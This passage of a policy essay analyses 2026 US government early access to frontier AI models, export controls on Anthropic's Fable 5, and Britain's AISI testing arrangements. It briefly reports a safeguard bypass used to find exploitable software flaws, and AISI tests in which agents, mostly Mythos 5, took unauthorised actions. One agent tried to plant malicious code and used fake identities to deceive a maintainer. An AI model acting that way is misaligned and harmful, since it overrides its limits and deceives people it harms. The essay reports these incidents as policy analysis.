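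The 30 days come before a limited release, so the government's lead over the public can be much longer than 30 days. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations 63 days before it sold a comparable model to everyone. If the government had also had access 30 days before those organisations, it would have been 93 days ahead of ordinary customers.

Officials had wanted more time, and a draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The White House postponed the signing over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to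 the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The dispute was therefore about delay rather than government access, since the leading companies already let the American testing centre, CAISI, examine unreleased models.

That makes the 30-day figure weak evidence of how much time the government needs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether 30 days is the minimum for a cybersecurity review or just the period that proved negotiable. The order does not explain the figure. Participation is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be worse placed to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

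The classified threshold could complicate any later agreement with China, because an agreed limit needs shared tests and Washington has decided to keep its own test secret. Negotiators could write a separate public test for a treaty, but American officials would then have to agree on a limit without telling China how it compared with their classified threshold.

Early access also lets a government learn about a model but gives it no control over the company's work on it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. A company can keep using the model internally and training its successor while officials run their tests.

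### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government restricted a model that was already on sale. On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

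Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

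Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company called it a narrow method that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained almost nothing from this bypass, and q in the earlier head-start formula was close to 1. Anthropic was losing sales when it made this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed it in an open letter, and by Anthropic's account CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

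On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter, he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

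In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. The company promised American officials expanded early access to its strongest future models and their safeguards.

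This episode is evidence against the view that states mainly guard the months before release. A person close to Anthropic, quoted by Reuters, said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch. Officials then let foreigners buy the model on 9 June but withdrew their access three days later, when officials came to doubt the safeguards. They were protecting the abilities that the safeguards restricted, and those abilities were as valuable after the launch as before.

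The directive also exposes a weakness in any agreement that relies on testing after release. An evaluator abroad who opened an account on 9 June and planned 20 business days of tests would have had three days before losing access to the model. A state could use the same power during a dispute to stop a rival from checking a released model. An agreement would have to guarantee that evaluators keep their access even when ordinary customers lose theirs.

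An agreement to let Chinese evaluators test American models would probably also have to settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's directive treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export, even though the model stays on an American server. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 point the other way, and a bill in Congress would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If the department's interpretation stands, a Chinese evaluator would need an American licence to ask an American model even one question.

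Officials continued to influence launches after the dispute ended. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, then released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished the testing framework required by the June order by early August. That month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary.

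### Britain loses its place and gets it back

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had better access to American models than any other foreign body. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems from several stages of development, configurations that customers never saw, and internal security information. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, AISI was among the teams that attacked its safeguards. AISI also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise limited to selected American organisations.

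Anthropic did not give AISI the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September. Kelly reported that similar American bodies got access and that the decision raised fears of growing protectionism among US developers. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

A recent accident may explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the company's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls. Ticong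 (2026) describes the accident in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* but does not explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently.

A second explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) named the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

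*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons a senior American official gave Politico for wanting the US to review models first. The government wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and the developers were, in the official's words, "American companies". The official said that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

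That last claim is hard to reconcile with the launch of Fable 5, when AISI attacked the safeguards in the same weeks as the US government. Perhaps American testers finished first even then, or perhaps the official was describing a recent change as a long-standing rule. A long-standing rule would be much better evidence of what Washington values than an improvised one.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, 17 days after it became public. The next day the British government said that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who said a recent summit with King Charles had helped by bringing ministers and company leaders together. Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, telling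 Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The American side gave no public reason at the time. The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether AISI now gets models at the same time as American testers or only after them. If American officials used their full 30 days and AISI then took 20 business days, a company would have to finish a model about two months before sharing it with anyone else, and a company in a hurry would cut the British test first.

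### A head start for defenders

Washington said it wanted to go first so that it had time to secure American systems. The order supports this, as it directs early access toward operators of critical infrastructure and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the delivery of fixes. When the controls on Mythos 5 eased in June, American organisations that run or defend such infrastructure were the first to get it back. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI likewise told the US government about the cryptography weaknesses before anyone else.

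Commercial motives are harder to rule out than the official explanation suggests. The phrase about American companies sounds more like a claim of ownership than a security argument. But AISI doesn't sell models, and Anthropic would lose few customers from an early test in London. Most of the commercial pressure in 2026 was against the restrictions and came from companies that wanted shorter reviews and wider sales.

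Simple arithmetic shows how much time defenders gain. Let P be the number of days they need to fix the flaws that a model reveals, and W the number of days in which only their own government and its chosen defenders have the model. The period in which an outside tester could exploit unfixed flaws is then:

exposed days = P − W, or zero if W is longer than P

The table applies this to the three review periods that people argued over in May. The repair times are invented.

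| Time needed for repairs | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 exposed days | 0 | 0 |
| 45 days | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| 120 days | 106 | 90 | 30 |

Exposure does harm only if the outside tester misuses what it learns or lets it leak. Suppose that repairs take 45 days and the government has the model to itself for the first 30, so outside testers have access for 15 days before the repairs are finished. If the chance that British testers cause a leak is 2%, the expected loss is 0.3 days. If the chance that a rival government uses the flaws is 80%, the expected loss is 12 days, which is 40 times the loss with an ally under the same schedule, model and test.

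Restricting access can also lead allies to seek alternatives. RUSI's commentary argues that the June directive showed allies that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. It predicts that governments will respond by building their own models or relying on downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore already builds its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen. A group including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a British frontier model.

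### China and the incident channel

The June letter is the clearest American statement about rivals because it named China and Russia as countries whose military intelligence services must not get the models. If American officials were ready to shut down a product sold worldwide because Chinese officers might get past its safeguards, they would hardly give those officers a version without safeguards.

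Washington and Beijing have nonetheless begun to cooperate on AI in narrower ways. But neither the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed to in September nor the incident-warning system Lim and Kok described would give one country's evaluators access to the other's models. Under an incident system, a state reports an incident after it happens and chooses how much to disclose.

Even so, an incident report can reveal a capability. If an American company's unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked a foreign network, a warning to Beijing would show that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Critics of early testing fear the same kind of disclosure on a larger scale. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, so the government may have many incidents it could pass on. Whether either state sends such a warning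 will be better evidence of its attitude than the existence of the channel.

China's own conduct is harder to judge. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but that shows little about whether Beijing would let Americans test a model before its release. If Beijing restricted overseas access to its most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered, China too would be guarding both its models' abilities and when foreigners learn of them.

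### Whether the British case predicts the Chinese one

The British dispute supports two opposite predictions. People who doubt that a state would ever grant a rival early access can point out that Britain is among America's closest allies, has run joint tests with it since 2024 and still had to wait. If officials want American systems secured before Britain sees a model, they will want this even more before China sees one. People who think the drawbacks of early access are tolerable can answer that every restriction ended within weeks.

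| Restriction | Who lost or lacked access | How long it lasted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from 12 June | Everyone, because Anthropic could not identify foreigners | 19 days | A way around the safeguards, and possible diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | Everyone at first, then everyone outside an approved group | 14 days for the first approved organisations | The same |
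| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Everyone except a small group of partners | 13 days | Time to work out a lasting process for releases with the government |
| Mythos 5.1, from 1 September | AISI, among others | At least 40 days for AISI, up to the reported reversal | None from Anthropic; American officials later cited the security of American systems |

The short durations reflect who was complaining. American companies were losing money, security experts were losing a tool and a British minister was lobbying an ally. Refusing to let China test unreleased models would provoke none of those complaints, and Anthropic would lose no sales because it already turns away Chinese-owned customers. The quick reversals therefore show that it is hard to keep refusing friends and paying customers, but not that giving a rival access would do little harm.

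A rival could also offer more than Britain in return for early access. Britain has no frontier models of its own for American officials to worry about, so it can offer only its testers' skill and goodwill. China could offer tests of its unreleased models, which American intelligence would very much like to see. Washington might accept more risk for that than for British help.

On balance, the events of 2026 support doubts about giving a rival state access in a model's first weeks, when defenders have fixed the fewest flaws. They are much weaker evidence about access a month or two later. The order itself suggests a possible sequence in which the home government tests a model first, trusted defenders get access next, and foreign evaluators follow once the worst flaws are fixed.

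Such a sequence would still reveal a breach sooner than testing after release. In the earlier example, a model crosses an agreed limit on 1 March and comes out on 1 June. If the home government had the model to itself for 30 days and the rival's evaluators then needed 20 business days, they would find the breach at the end of April, about two months after it happened. The lag would be four weeks with immediate access and four months with tests after release. At the 4.2-month doubling time, the cheating company's best model would be at about 1.4 times the limit when the rival found out, compared with 1.2 times with immediate access and 1.9 times with tests after release.

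The sequence works only for models that companies hold for two months or more. If a company launches a model within 30 days of finishing it, the home government's window takes up all the time before release. A waiting period would also not protect abilities that safeguards still hide after launch. The June directive and the decision on Mythos 5.1 both concerned such abilities. From 1 September, a British tester with a Fable 5.1 account lacked access only to the version with looser safeguards.

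### What would settle the matter

AISI already has some of the missing evidence, since it knows when it received each model after 12 October, in which version, and how long before launch. If it now gets models as early as CAISI does, the September request was a brief experiment. If it regularly gets them a few days before launch while American officials get them a month before, Washington has kept its priority and dropped only the outright ban. The British government doesn't comment on which models it tests, but it could publish average lead times without naming any company.

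Repair times matter even more for a deal with a rival. The new clearinghouse should learn how quickly American organisations install fixes after a model finds a flaw. If they fix nearly all serious flaws within 30 days, delaying foreign tests by a month would remove most of the defensive objection to them. If the typical repair takes four months, a delay long enough to protect defenders would often run past the model's release.

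Neither record would show whether officials object mainly to the date of a test or to the version of the model that a rival would see. Two offers could help tell which. In the first, an American company would let Chinese evaluators test an old closed model with its safeguards off. This would give away almost no head start, because the public would have had better models for a long time. In the second, the company would let them test a new model in the week before its launch, with the safeguards on. A government that accepted only the first offer would be guarding its head start. If it accepted only the second, it would be guarding the capabilities that the safeguards block, and moving the tests to after release would not win its consent.
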